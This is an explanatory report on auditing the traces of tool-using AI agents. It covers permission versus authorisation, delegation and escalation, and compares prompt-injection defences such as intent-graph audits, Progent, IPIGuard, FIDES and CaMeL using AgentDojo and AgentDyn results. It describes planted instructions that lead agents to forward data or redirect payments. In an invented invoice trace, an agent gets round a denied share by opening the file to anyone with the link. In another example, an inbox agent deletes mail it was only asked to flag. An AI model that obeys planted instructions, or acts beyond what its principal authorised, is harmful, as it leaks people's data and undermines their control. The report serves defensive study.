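# Auditing the traces of tool-using AI agents: permissions, delegation, sensitive data and escalation

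## What an agent's trace records and what a permission boundary is

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. The actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like search a mailbox, query a database or delete a file. Many agents can also pass part of a task to another agent. An agent may have mistakenly sent a message or emptied a folder before anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's mistakes stay in the text until somebody acts on them.

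Each run leaves a trace, the ordered record of what the agent read, called, delegated, asked and changed. Auditing the trace means reading it to establish whether the agent stayed within its authority, handled sensitive data properly, and refused or asked when it should have. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that any company might face. An agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Somebody has to find out what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues think that most deployed systems do not let anyone answer these questions with confidence.

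### How an agent runs

A language model takes in text and produces text, so the program around it has to do things like open files and send emails. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls this program the harness and defines it as all the code that runs between one call to the model and the next. The harness also writes the log, so what an auditor can later know depends largely on how its developers built it.

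*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one accepts, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message without requesting another call, and control returns to the user.

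In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model's first output contains some reasoning and a call to the shell tool, which specifies a folder to work in and a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt under the same identifier as the call. After further rounds, the model writes a closing message saying it has added a diagram. That message ends the turn, but the main product of the run is the changed file on the user's disk. The difference matters to an auditor because the message is only the agent's account of the change and could be wrong.

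Delegation adds a second loop. The harness gives another agent a task and selected data, and that agent works in its own context and returns a result. A complete trace therefore branches wherever one agent hands work to another.

### What each entry holds

Nian and colleagues list the actions that an auditor needs to see: tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. Shah and Kathrotia list the fields within each entry. The list below combines theirs with the items in Bolin's loop. It describes a good trace, and many real traces record much less.

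| Kind of entry | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Request | The user's words, and the standing instructions in force when they arrived |
| Tool call | The tool's name, the arguments, an identifier, the time, and the permission or approval under which the call ran |
| Result | The output under the same identifier, or an error; the source of any content that came in |
| Delegation | The task, the data and authority that went with it, and what the other agent returned |
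| Approval or denial | The exact question or call, the answer, who or what gave it, and when |
| Effect | The change outside the agent, such as a file's new sharing setting |
| Closing message | The agent's own report to the user |

Effects are the hardest of these to get from the agent's side of the log, because a tool may report success after doing nothing, or do more than its output shows. For tasks on files, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the test machine's state before and after the run, and also keeps the shell commands.

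The prompt is a poor substitute for the trace. It grows with every step and at first contains nearly everything, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the prompt with a shorter list of items that represents the earlier conversation, and part of that list is encrypted. An auditor needs the full history, so the harness has to store it separately.

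Logging standards differ in what they keep, but most divide a trace into spans, each recording one operation with a start and an end. OpenAI's *Tracing module* for its agent toolkit works this way. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for monitoring software, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still have the status "Development". When an agent runs a tool, the conventions require the name of the operation and, if it failed, the type of error. They recommend recording the tool's name and the call's identifier. Arguments and results are optional, and the software should leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless a developer switches them on.

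Omitting content by default is reasonable because content is bulky, privacy rules may forbid keeping it, and the engineers who monitor a system's performance should perhaps not read its users' mail. But the default log of a file-sharing call would show only that the agent called the sharing tool, not the file or its recipients. Whether such a record can support any verdict is a separate question.

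### Permission and authorisation

A permission is what the system technically lets the agent do, whereas an authorisation is what the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, has agreed that it may do. Zhang and colleagues open with a user, Emily, who asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent returns the suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. It had permission to do so, and the deleted emails were only promotions, but it lacked authorisation because Emily had asked for suggestions and kept the decision for herself.

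Conversely, a principal may ask for something the system does not allow, and the call then fails. The denial shows where the agent's permission ended, but not what the principal wanted.

In older computer systems the two notions were close. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a founding text of computer security, defines "authorize" as granting a principal access to certain information, so the authorisation is more or less the entry in the access list. (Their principal is the party that receives the access. This report uses the word as most writing on agents does, in its sense from the law of agency, where the principal is the party that gives the task.) Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to how agents receive their authority. A machine can check an access list, but an agent gets most of its authority from sentences such as "tidy up my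 inbox", which don't set a boundary that a machine can check. They propose writing down the boundary for each case in an "authorisation contract".

The permission boundary of a task is the line between the actions the agent may take and those it may not. Most of the disagreement in this field is about where that line runs and whether the system's settings or the principal's words determine it. The boundary can also change during a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a test in which a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws the task after 45 minutes. A query in the fiftieth minute might still succeed, but it would be outside what the user had agreed to.

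A single agent's permissions can be set in several places, as they are in Codex. Before the user's request, the Codex harness inserts a message that describes which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access and when it must ask before running a command. This message only instructs the model, while separate code, the sandbox, enforces limits on the shell tool. The sandbox does not cover tools that the user has connected from elsewhere, so their makers have to supply their own guardrails. One run can therefore contain an instruction, an enforced limit and a tool that Codex does not limit at all, and an auditor who reads "the agent may write only to this folder" has to know which of these the sentence describes. If the settings change during a conversation, the harness appends a new message and leaves the old one in place. Bolin says this keeps the model cheaper to run, but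 it also preserves the order in which the permissions changed.

One way to narrow the gap between permission and authorisation is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argue that a narrow grant limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the ways privileged programs can interfere with one another, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. If Emily's agent had held permission only to read her mail, it could not have deleted any.

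The principle is harder to apply to a general assistant than to a payroll program, because the assistant's task isn't known until the user types it. An assistant that both sorts mail and pays bills needs either a broad standing grant or a fresh grant for each task. Even a fresh grant can allow more than the task requires. An agent that has to share one file needs a sharing tool, and the tool will probably accept other files and recipients unless somebody also restricts its arguments.

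### Planted instructions and the word "escalation"

The harness appends whatever a tool returns to the same prompt that holds the user's request, and the model may treat any of that text as an instruction. Outsiders can exploit this through indirect prompt injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define it as an attack in which malicious instructions in external content, such as a web page, an email, a code repository or a tool's output, later enter the prompt through the application's normal operation. They distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. An injected instruction can look innocent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a user who asks for a summary of unread messages, one of which tells the agent to forward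 the thread to an outside address. Forwarding a thread is routine, but here the request came from a stranger rather than the user.

An agent that is unsure whether an instruction or action falls within its task can escalate, which usually means handing the decision to a person or a higher authority before acting. *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should ask before they act, concerns escalation in this sense. Security engineers use "privilege escalation" to mean nearly the opposite, gaining access beyond what was granted, and Shah and Kathrotia use the term this way when they describe a system that blocks it. An auditor would welcome a request for a decision in a trace but would report access beyond what was granted. From here on, "escalation" means only handing up a decision, and "privilege gain" means an agent gaining access beyond what it was granted.

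### An eight-step trace

The trace below, including the company, manager and agents in it, is invented and far shorter than many real ones. It starts with a manager's request to an office agent: "Summarise the overdue invoices and share the summary with my team."

| Step | Kind of entry | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call | Reads the overdue invoices | The invoice table, which includes bank details |
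| 2 | Delegation | Asks a chart agent for a chart and attaches the whole table | The chart agent starts work |
| 3 | Tool call by the chart agent | Sends the rows to an outside service | A chart |
| 4 | Tool call | Reads the team's contacts | The team's addresses, and a planted note that asks the agent to copy an outside address |
| 5 | Tool call | Tries to share the file with the team and the outside address | A denial |
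| 6 | Tool call | Opens the file to anyone with the link | Success |
| 7 | Request for approval | Asks the manager, "Share the summary with the team?" | "Yes" |
| 8 | Closing message | Reports, "Shared with your team." | The run ends |

The manager's sentence specifies only a summary and its audience, the team. It does not mention charts, outside services or links, but a person giving the same task to a colleague would not have mentioned them either. The table does not show the company's written policy, the reason for the denial at step 5, what the manager could see on the screen when answering at step 7, or whether anybody used the link. Real auditors often have to work with gaps like these, and how much each gap matters depends on what they think they are checking.

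There are four main views of how to check whether an agent stayed within its permissions. The most mechanical is to compare each tool call and its arguments with written rules about what the agent may do. People who worry more about leaks would follow sensitive data from where it enters the run to every place it reaches, since a call that looks harmless can carry a table of bank details. Others would check at each handover that the receiving agent got no more authority than the previous agent held, and preferably only what the subtask needed. Zhang and colleagues would count any step outside what the manager had authorised as a violation, even if the system permitted it and nobody was harmed.

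## The case for checking every tool call against written rules

An office agent summarising overdue invoices doesn't need to delete calendar entries or pay suppliers. Anyone who knows the request and the available tools can work out most of what a legitimate run will need before the agent reads any email. People who favour written rules want to record that expectation first, then have ordinary code check every tool call against it. A planted instruction may still fool the model later in the run, but it can't change rules that have already been written. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes this as constraining what the agent can do rather than what it reads.

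A rule checker, which is code that tests a trace against written rules, also gives the same answer every time for the same trace and costs very little to run. Shah and Kathrotia recommend putting such checks first, partly because of the low cost and partly because a language model that inspects untrusted content can itself be targeted by instructions planted there.

### Three kinds of rule

A tool rule lists the tools the agent may call, which for the invoice task might be the invoice table, the contact list, a text editor and the file-sharing tool. An argument rule restricts what the agent may pass to a permitted tool, for example by limiting the recipients of a shared file to company addresses. An order rule requires one step before another, such as the manager's approval before the agent shares anything.

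When an agent breaks a rule of any of these kinds, it does so at a particular call, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the breach. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, because a finite part of the trace is enough to show a violation. "The agent must eventually tell the manager" is not a safety property, because at any point in the run the agent might still do it.

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) identified exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a system as it runs, and introduced automata to specify them. His monitor observes the system's actions, has no information about what the system will do next and can intervene only by aborting the run. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) summarises his result that such a monitor can enforce the safety properties and no other policies.

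A security automaton has a set of states and, for each state, a list of the actions it permits and the state each action leads to. For example, a rule might require the agent to get approval before it shares a file. The automaton starts in the state "not approved", which permits reading but not sharing. The manager's approval moves it to the state "approved", which permits both. If the agent tries to share a file before approval, the monitor stops the run. Rules about tools and arguments need only one state, but a rule about the order of actions needs more than one because the check depends on what has already happened.

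An auditor can run the same automaton over the trace afterwards, although it is then too late to stop anything. The recorded actions must be enough to decide whether the run complied, which is the first of two conditions in Basin and colleagues' (2012) restatement of Schneider's result. Agents' logs often do not meet this condition. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent traces through a monitor for rules about history. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action.

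### From a request to an intent graph

Shavit's audit turns the request into rules automatically. Before the agent starts, a language model receives only the agent's standing instructions, the user's request and the full tool catalogue, which gives each tool's name, parameters and a one-line description. The model returns an "intent graph", G = (V, E, Λ, Π, R). The table illustrates its parts with the invoice task.

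| Part | Meaning | Invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| V, goals | The steps the task needs | Read the invoices, find the team, write the summary, share it |
| E, edges | Which goals must come before which others | Sharing waits for the summary |
| Λ, tools | The tools that serve each goal | The sharing tool, for the last goal |
| Π, scope | A true-or-false test on a call's arguments | The query must ask for overdue invoices |
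| R, repetition | Whether the agent may pursue a goal more than once | Yes, by default, for every goal |

The model's instructions favour a small graph. It should list only tools that the request plausibly needs, because the audit will block the rest. It should restrict an argument only when the request itself settles the value, and leave open anything the agent will have to look up. It should add an edge only where one step needs another's result or the user stated the order. The graphs in Shavit's tests averaged 3.5 goals and 4.1 tools, from catalogues of 11 to 28 tools, and 61% of the goals left the arguments open.

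From then on, ordinary code tests each call in a fixed sequence:

1. It finds the goals whose preconditions the run has met, and among them the goals that allow this tool. If there are none, it blocks the call as unknown or out of order.
2. It runs the scope test for each remaining goal. If the arguments fail every test, it flags the call.
3. It simulates which further goals the call would unlock, and blocks the call if that would open up administrative powers.
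4. It compares the arguments with those of calls that failed earlier, and flags a match within 30 seconds.
5. It allows anything that is left and marks the goal as met.

The whole sequence takes a median of 5.7 microseconds. The simulation in the third step never caught a malicious call in Shavit's tests, and the comparison in the fourth caught few, so most of the detection depends on the graph itself.

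In one test task, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people coming to a networking event. The graph contains only calendar and contact lookups. But the event's description contains a planted instruction to email an outsider, and the agent tries to follow it. The audit lets both lookups through and blocks the email because no goal allows the sending tool.

This design assumes that an attacker can control what tools return but not the request or the tool catalogue. A poisoned tool description would violate that assumption before the run began.

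Shavit adds two ways to reduce false flags, which are legitimate actions that the audit marks as violations. The first exempts local reads, which are calls that only look up the user's own data, such as mail, files or calendar entries. Shavit sorted 69 tools by hand and found 44 local reads, 24 tools that write something or act on the outside world, and one that fetches web pages. Shavit kept the web tool under audit because a web address can carry data out.

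The second sends the remaining flagged calls to a reasoning model. This reviewer receives the request, the graph, the earlier calls with their arguments and the reason for the flag. It can run short expressions, for example to test whether a recipient's name appears in the request. It never receives the tools' outputs, so planted text can reach it only if the agent has copied some of that text into a call's arguments. If the reviewer fails or returns unreadable output, the flag stays.

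### AgentDojo and the replay

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the test environment that has supplied most of the evidence for this approach. The environment simulates four settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It contains 97 user tasks, such as paying the bill in a given file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. In each case, the attacker plants an instruction in an email, file or web page that the agent reads during its task.

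Code scores each run by examining the agent's answer and the state of the simulated applications before and after. This establishes whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the scorer because a successful injection might hijack the scorer too.

Shavit ran the audit over stored traces rather than live in these environments, so the agent could not react to it. The traces were published logs of a GPT-4o version from May 2024. They included one run without an attack for each of the 97 tasks and 629 runs with an attack, of which 300 attacks succeeded. Shavit used 21 tasks to develop the audit and the other 76 for the main results, and extracted three graphs for each task. Shavit counted an attack as stopped if the audit would have flagged or blocked the agent's first malicious call. This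 assumes that the agent would not then have found another route.

### What the rules caught and what they cost

On the 76 test tasks, the full audit cut attack success from 45.7% to 3.3%. It also flagged or blocked at least one call in 40% of the runs without an attack.

The table below breaks the result down by kind of rule. It uses Shavit's second measure, which requires the audit to catch the first malicious call that does more than read the user's own data. This measure suits the versions that exempt local reads, because they are designed to let an attacker's opening email search pass and to catch the step that does the harm.

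| Rules in force | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks with a flag or block | Ordinary tasks with a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and order | 7.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, local reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| Tools, arguments and order, local reads exempt | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |

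Rules about which tools an agent may call stop most of the attacks on their own. They cannot stop an attack that uses the same tools as the user's task, which Debenedetti and colleagues found to be possible in 17% of their cases. For example, paying the user's bill and transferring money to an attacker both require the payment tool, and only the account number differs. Rules about a tool's arguments can check that number, so they reduce attack success further.

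Order rules are less worthwhile than tool and argument rules. Adding them to the other two lowers attack success by about two percentage points but nearly doubles the share of ordinary tasks that the audit blocks. On the development tasks, steps taken in an unexpected order accounted for 26 of 35 false flags, missing tools for 7, and argument rules for 2. An agent can often do its work in several sensible orders, and the graph may record only one.

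Exempting local reads, however, did not weaken security at the harmful step. Extending the exemption to web pages did weaken it, and raised attack success for the full audit from 2.0% to 5.8%.

Shavit regards the version that has rules for tools and arguments and exempts local reads as the best compromise. With it, 4.3% of attacks succeed and 8.8% of ordinary tasks are blocked. The attack figure is calculated as if flagged calls never go ahead, but the 8.8% includes only outright blocks. A company could therefore get both figures only if somebody reviewed the flags, and flags or blocks turn up in about a quarter of ordinary tasks.

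The reasoning model can do some of that reviewing. Shavit tested it with the same version on one of the three graphs for each task. The reviewer cleared 7 of 28 flagged legitimate calls and none of 226 flagged harmful ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per decision. This reduced the share of ordinary tasks with flags from 27.6% to 21.1%, so people would still have to deal with flags in about one ordinary task in five. With the full audit and no exemption for reads, it cleared 23 of 73 legitimate calls and 1 of 238 malicious ones, an email search that could also have served the user's own task. The reviewer therefore rarely lets an attack through, but Shavit did not test attacks designed to persuade it.

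Shavit has a commercial interest in the subject as an employee of Silverfort, a security vendor, but the paper includes several results that are unfavourable to the audit. One of AgentDojo's built-in defences, the tool filter, has a language model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts. In live runs on the same 76 tasks, 6.5% of attacks succeeded against this defence, and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than without a defence. A list of tools may therefore provide most of the benefit without a graph.

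The agent in the logs was also a 2024 model. When Shavit tried the same attack on a newer model, GPT-5.2, with no defence, the model followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs, so the audit had nothing to prevent. The 45.7% and 3.3% therefore measure protection for an older agent that was easier to trick.

In a further experiment, Shavit joined AgentDojo runs into long sessions and had a different person take over the account partway through. The audit's verdicts detected the change no better than chance. Because the audit drew its rules from the request, the new person's requests produced new graphs, and the agent's calls fitted them.

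### Rules that change during the run

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses similar rules but allows them to change as the agent learns more. A Progent policy is a set of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as matching a pattern or belonging to a list. The code checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and refuses any call that matches neither. After a refusal, it can end the run, ask the user or return an error message with an instruction to try something else.

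Their example shows why a policy might have to change. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy, which a language model writes from the user's request, allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to summarize recent emails on Slack, so the agent needs more tools. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, so the agent may seem to need the email-sending tool too. Both the legitimate request and the malicious one come from text that the agent has read.

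When the language model proposes a new policy, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, to check whether the current policy already allows every call that the new one would allow. If it does, the new policy takes effect at once. If the new policy would allow even one call that the current one doesn't, it needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore shrink but not grow, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

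In live AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically in this test, to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% reflects how well the language model wrote the policies, not the guarantee. Without any updates to the first policy, attack success was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions.

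*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent does not address attacks on the agent's text output and depends on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. It adds that malicious tool results could loosen the policy through the update mechanism. The solver prevents this only if whoever approves expansions rejects the bad ones.

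*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to a fixed plan. Before reading any outside data, the agent draws up a graph in which each node is a tool call and each edge shows that one call needs another's result. It marks any arguments it doesn't know yet and fills them in later. During the run it follows the graph, and it may add only calls that read data without changing anything.

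A fixed plan doesn't solve the problem of the shared payment tool, because planted text could still supply the wrong account number for a planned payment. To prevent this, An and colleagues prompt the model to turn any instruction it finds in the data into a separate new call. Their system then returns a fake message that the call succeeded, so the model can treat the instruction as finished and go back to filling in the user's payment.

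With GPT-4o-mini, IPIGuard cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 27.2% to 0.6%. The agent completed 67.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 68.0% without the defence. The Progent and IPIGuard tests used different models and attacks, so their figures don't show which system is better, but both used live runs in which the agent could respond to a refusal.

### When the plan leaves out a legitimate step

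The main worry about all these systems is that nobody can list every legitimate step in advance. Shavit's graphs covered every call in only 84.9% of the undisturbed runs, so at least 15% of ordinary tasks needed a tool that the graph left out.

Letting the agent read more freely helps it complete more tasks. In An and colleagues' tests, the agent completed 69.1% of ordinary tasks with IPIGuard's extra read-only calls and 51.6% without them. The extra calls also raised attack success from 0.3% to 0.6%. An and colleagues attribute the rise to harmless acts that AgentDojo counts as attacks, such as visiting a website the attacker named. Shavit's treatment of web pages suggests more caution, because the web address the agent visits could contain the user's data.

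Free reading doesn't help when the agent discovers that it has to do something new. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan in response to what it finds, and introduces 60 tasks that all do. These take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and each contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. The table gives the paper's results for GPT-4o. DRIFT, the last system in the table, makes constraints from an initial plan and uses a second check to relax them during the run.

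| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

Most attacks still fail under these defenses, but the agent also fails to complete most of its tasks. The tool filter discards tools that seem irrelevant at the start but turn out to be essential. Progent's language model makes errors when it assigns permissions over a larger set of tools, and these accumulate until the policy blocks nearly everything useful. The results also depend on the choice of model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 25.0% of tasks under Progent, about half its undefended rate.

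Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because otherwise they kept stopping to ask. That makes the test harsher than ordinary use, where an agent could ask for the missing permission. With only 60 tasks, small differences between defences also mean little. Li and colleagues did not test IPIGuard, and nobody has yet reported results for Shavit's audit on these tasks. But the fall in completed work is too large to be due to chance, and it affects defences that had done well on AgentDojo.

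An and colleagues would restrict the requests instead. They argue that users should avoid telling an agent to act on whatever it finds in outside content, because planted instructions then look like part of the task. Their advice would rule out Alice's to-do list, the request Shi and colleagues use to illustrate Progent. The advice is probably sound for a payments agent, but many people want an assistant so that it can deal with what is in their inbox. For them, either a person has to make a fair number of the rule checker's decisions or many tasks will fail.

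### The invoice trace under the rules

Suppose the company in the eight-step invoice trace has an argument rule that limits sharing to its own addresses and an order rule that requires approval before sharing. At step 5 the agent tries to share the file with an outside address, which breaks the argument rule even though the system refuses the call. At step 6 it breaks the argument rule again by opening the file to anyone with the link. Both steps also break the order rule, because the manager doesn't approve the sharing until step 7.

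The company would probably have to write the address rule itself. The team's addresses don't appear in the manager's request, and Shavit's extraction leaves open any value the agent has to look up.

The delegation at step 2 is harder for the rules to handle. A strict tool rule would block the call to the chart agent, since the manager didn't ask for a chart. If the company adds the chart agent to the list to avoid such false flags, the call passes and the chart agent receives the bank details. At step 3 the chart agent sends the rows to an outside service. Shi and colleagues suggest giving each agent in a group its own policy, but a sensible policy for a chart agent would allow the service that draws its charts. To catch either step, the rules would have to depend on what the table contains, because a tool's name and the format of its arguments don't show that one column holds bank details.

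## The case for following sensitive data through the run

In the invoice trace, the customers' bank details leave the company through two calls. Sensible rules could allow each call on its own, and only the combination does harm. People who worry about leaks therefore want auditors to follow sensitive values from the tool that first returned them to everyone who received them.

Such leaks don't require an attacker. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an HR employee who asks an agent to send an update about a job candidate, using information from Gmail and Google Docs. The agent comes across the candidate's background check and includes it in the update to the hiring manager, who doesn't need to see the background check. The agent has access to the record and is supposed to write to the manager.

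Shavit's exemption for local reads assumes that the harm happens at a later call. Auditors who follow sensitive data through the run would agree, but to judge that call they need a record of what the agent had already read.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

The usual method attaches two labels to each piece of data. A confidentiality label records who may read it, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), code around each tool attaches the labels when the tool returns a result.

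The labels then spread to whatever the agent makes from the labelled data, a process security researchers call taint tracking. Anything made from several inputs takes the strictest confidentiality label and the lowest integrity label among them. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then only people in R(x) ∩ R(y) may read a text made from x and y. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is untrusted.

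Before each tool call, code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

1. A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if trusted data alone influenced the choice of call and its arguments.
2. A call that sends information may go ahead only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that information.

The second policy doesn't stop a planted instruction from steering the agent, but it limits what the attacker can obtain. An auditor with a labelled trace can apply both policies after the run.

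### The invoice table with labels

Suppose the company lets only the manager and the accounts staff read customers' bank details. Names, amounts and due dates may also go to the manager's team and to the outside chart service. The company trusts its own accounts system, so all the data starts out as trusted.

| Step | Data | Permitted readers | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names, amounts and due dates | Manager, accounts staff, team, chart service | Nothing has left yet |
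| 1 | Bank details | Manager, accounts staff | Nothing has left yet |
| 2 | The whole table, attached to the chart task | Manager, accounts staff | Passes if the chart agent acts for the manager inside the company and keeps the labels |
| 3 | Full rows, sent to the chart service | Manager, accounts staff | Fails, because the service is not a permitted reader |

If the office agent had attached only the names, amounts and due dates, the same call at step 3 would have passed.

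The service made the returned chart from the full rows, so under the spreading rule only the manager and the accounts staff may read it. The chart also came from outside the company, so it may count as untrusted. A strict audit would then flag any attempt to share it with the team, even if it shows only amounts by month.

### When everything the agent reads marks everything it writes

This over-labelling is worse with language models than with ordinary programs. A programmer can usually work out which inputs contributed to a program's output, but a model takes in the whole prompt, and nobody can reliably tell which parts shaped a particular sentence. The cautious course is to give everything the model writes the combined labels of everything it has read. Once the agent has read one untrusted email, the first policy then forbids every consequential call for the rest of the run. Shah and Kathrotia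 note that when a harness condenses a long history, one untrusted item can likewise mark the entire summary as untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that keeps the restricted data away from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use that name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES substitutes the value just before the call runs.

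For example, a user might ask for a summary of three emails to be sent as a Slack message. The planner requests the emails and receives a variable name. It passes the name to a quarantined model, which has no tools and writes the summary into another variable. The planner then sends that variable to the recipient the user named. An email could still corrupt the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient or add a tool call. The policy for the messaging tool can therefore require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message.

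The planner sometimes needs to learn something from the data to choose its next step, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and add this restriction to the label. A company might let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence a calendar entry, but not untrusted free text, because a single bit cannot contain a planted instruction.

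Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed in each of AgentDojo's four settings when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

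The second row shows the loss from over-labelling, and the third shows how much of that loss FIDES recovered. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly. A stronger model handled the variables better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent under the same checks grew from 8% to 16%.

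The zero result depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company couldn't know in advance which fields its attackers would use. They also hid data because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential, and left out the restricted answers. The test is therefore better evidence about planted instructions than about ordinary leaks.

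Later results are mixed. Microsoft's Agent Framework now documents FIDES mechanisms, which *APPA* (2026) used as a point of comparison. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied the FIDES policy to AgentDojo through a different enforcement system, alongside one of AgentDojo's own defences. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks, against 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from and 83.7% with AgentDojo's defence alone. FIDES may do better with its own way of hiding data. It can also use many more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of FIDES for agents that operate a computer added 29.6 times the undefended agent's tokens because it called the planner again with the full history at every step.

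### CaMeL and the plan written as a program

In the same test, a version of CaMeL, the other well-known design, added only 1.88 times the tokens. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes the whole plan as a Python program. A quarantined model processes untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values each new value depends on, and checks a policy before every tool call. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch.

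*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks were scored as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation on AgentDojo. In one, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file that the attacker had written. The other was a scoring error that occurred when the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word.

Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on 16 AgentDojo bank tasks, with three attempts at each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 attempts with the policy checks off and 18 with them on. No attack succeeded in the completed runs with checks, and only one in 240 succeeded without them. So most of the protection on these tasks came from writing the program before reading any untrusted data, while the label checks caused most of the lost work. The margins of error are wide because there were only 16 tasks.

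Their own agent, Randori, keeps the checks on but lets the program "endorse" untrusted data, relabelling it as trusted at a marked point. Randori completed 36 of 48 attempts with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. Both successes were the payment-file attack again. Labels can record that the file is untrusted, but once the program endorses its contents, an auditor can't tell from the labels that an attacker has replaced them. Endorsements still give auditors a list of the places where the program relabelled data as trusted, which they can review.

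Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection but no data policies, and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database told the system to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent did not obey the instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and emailed the data to the outsider.

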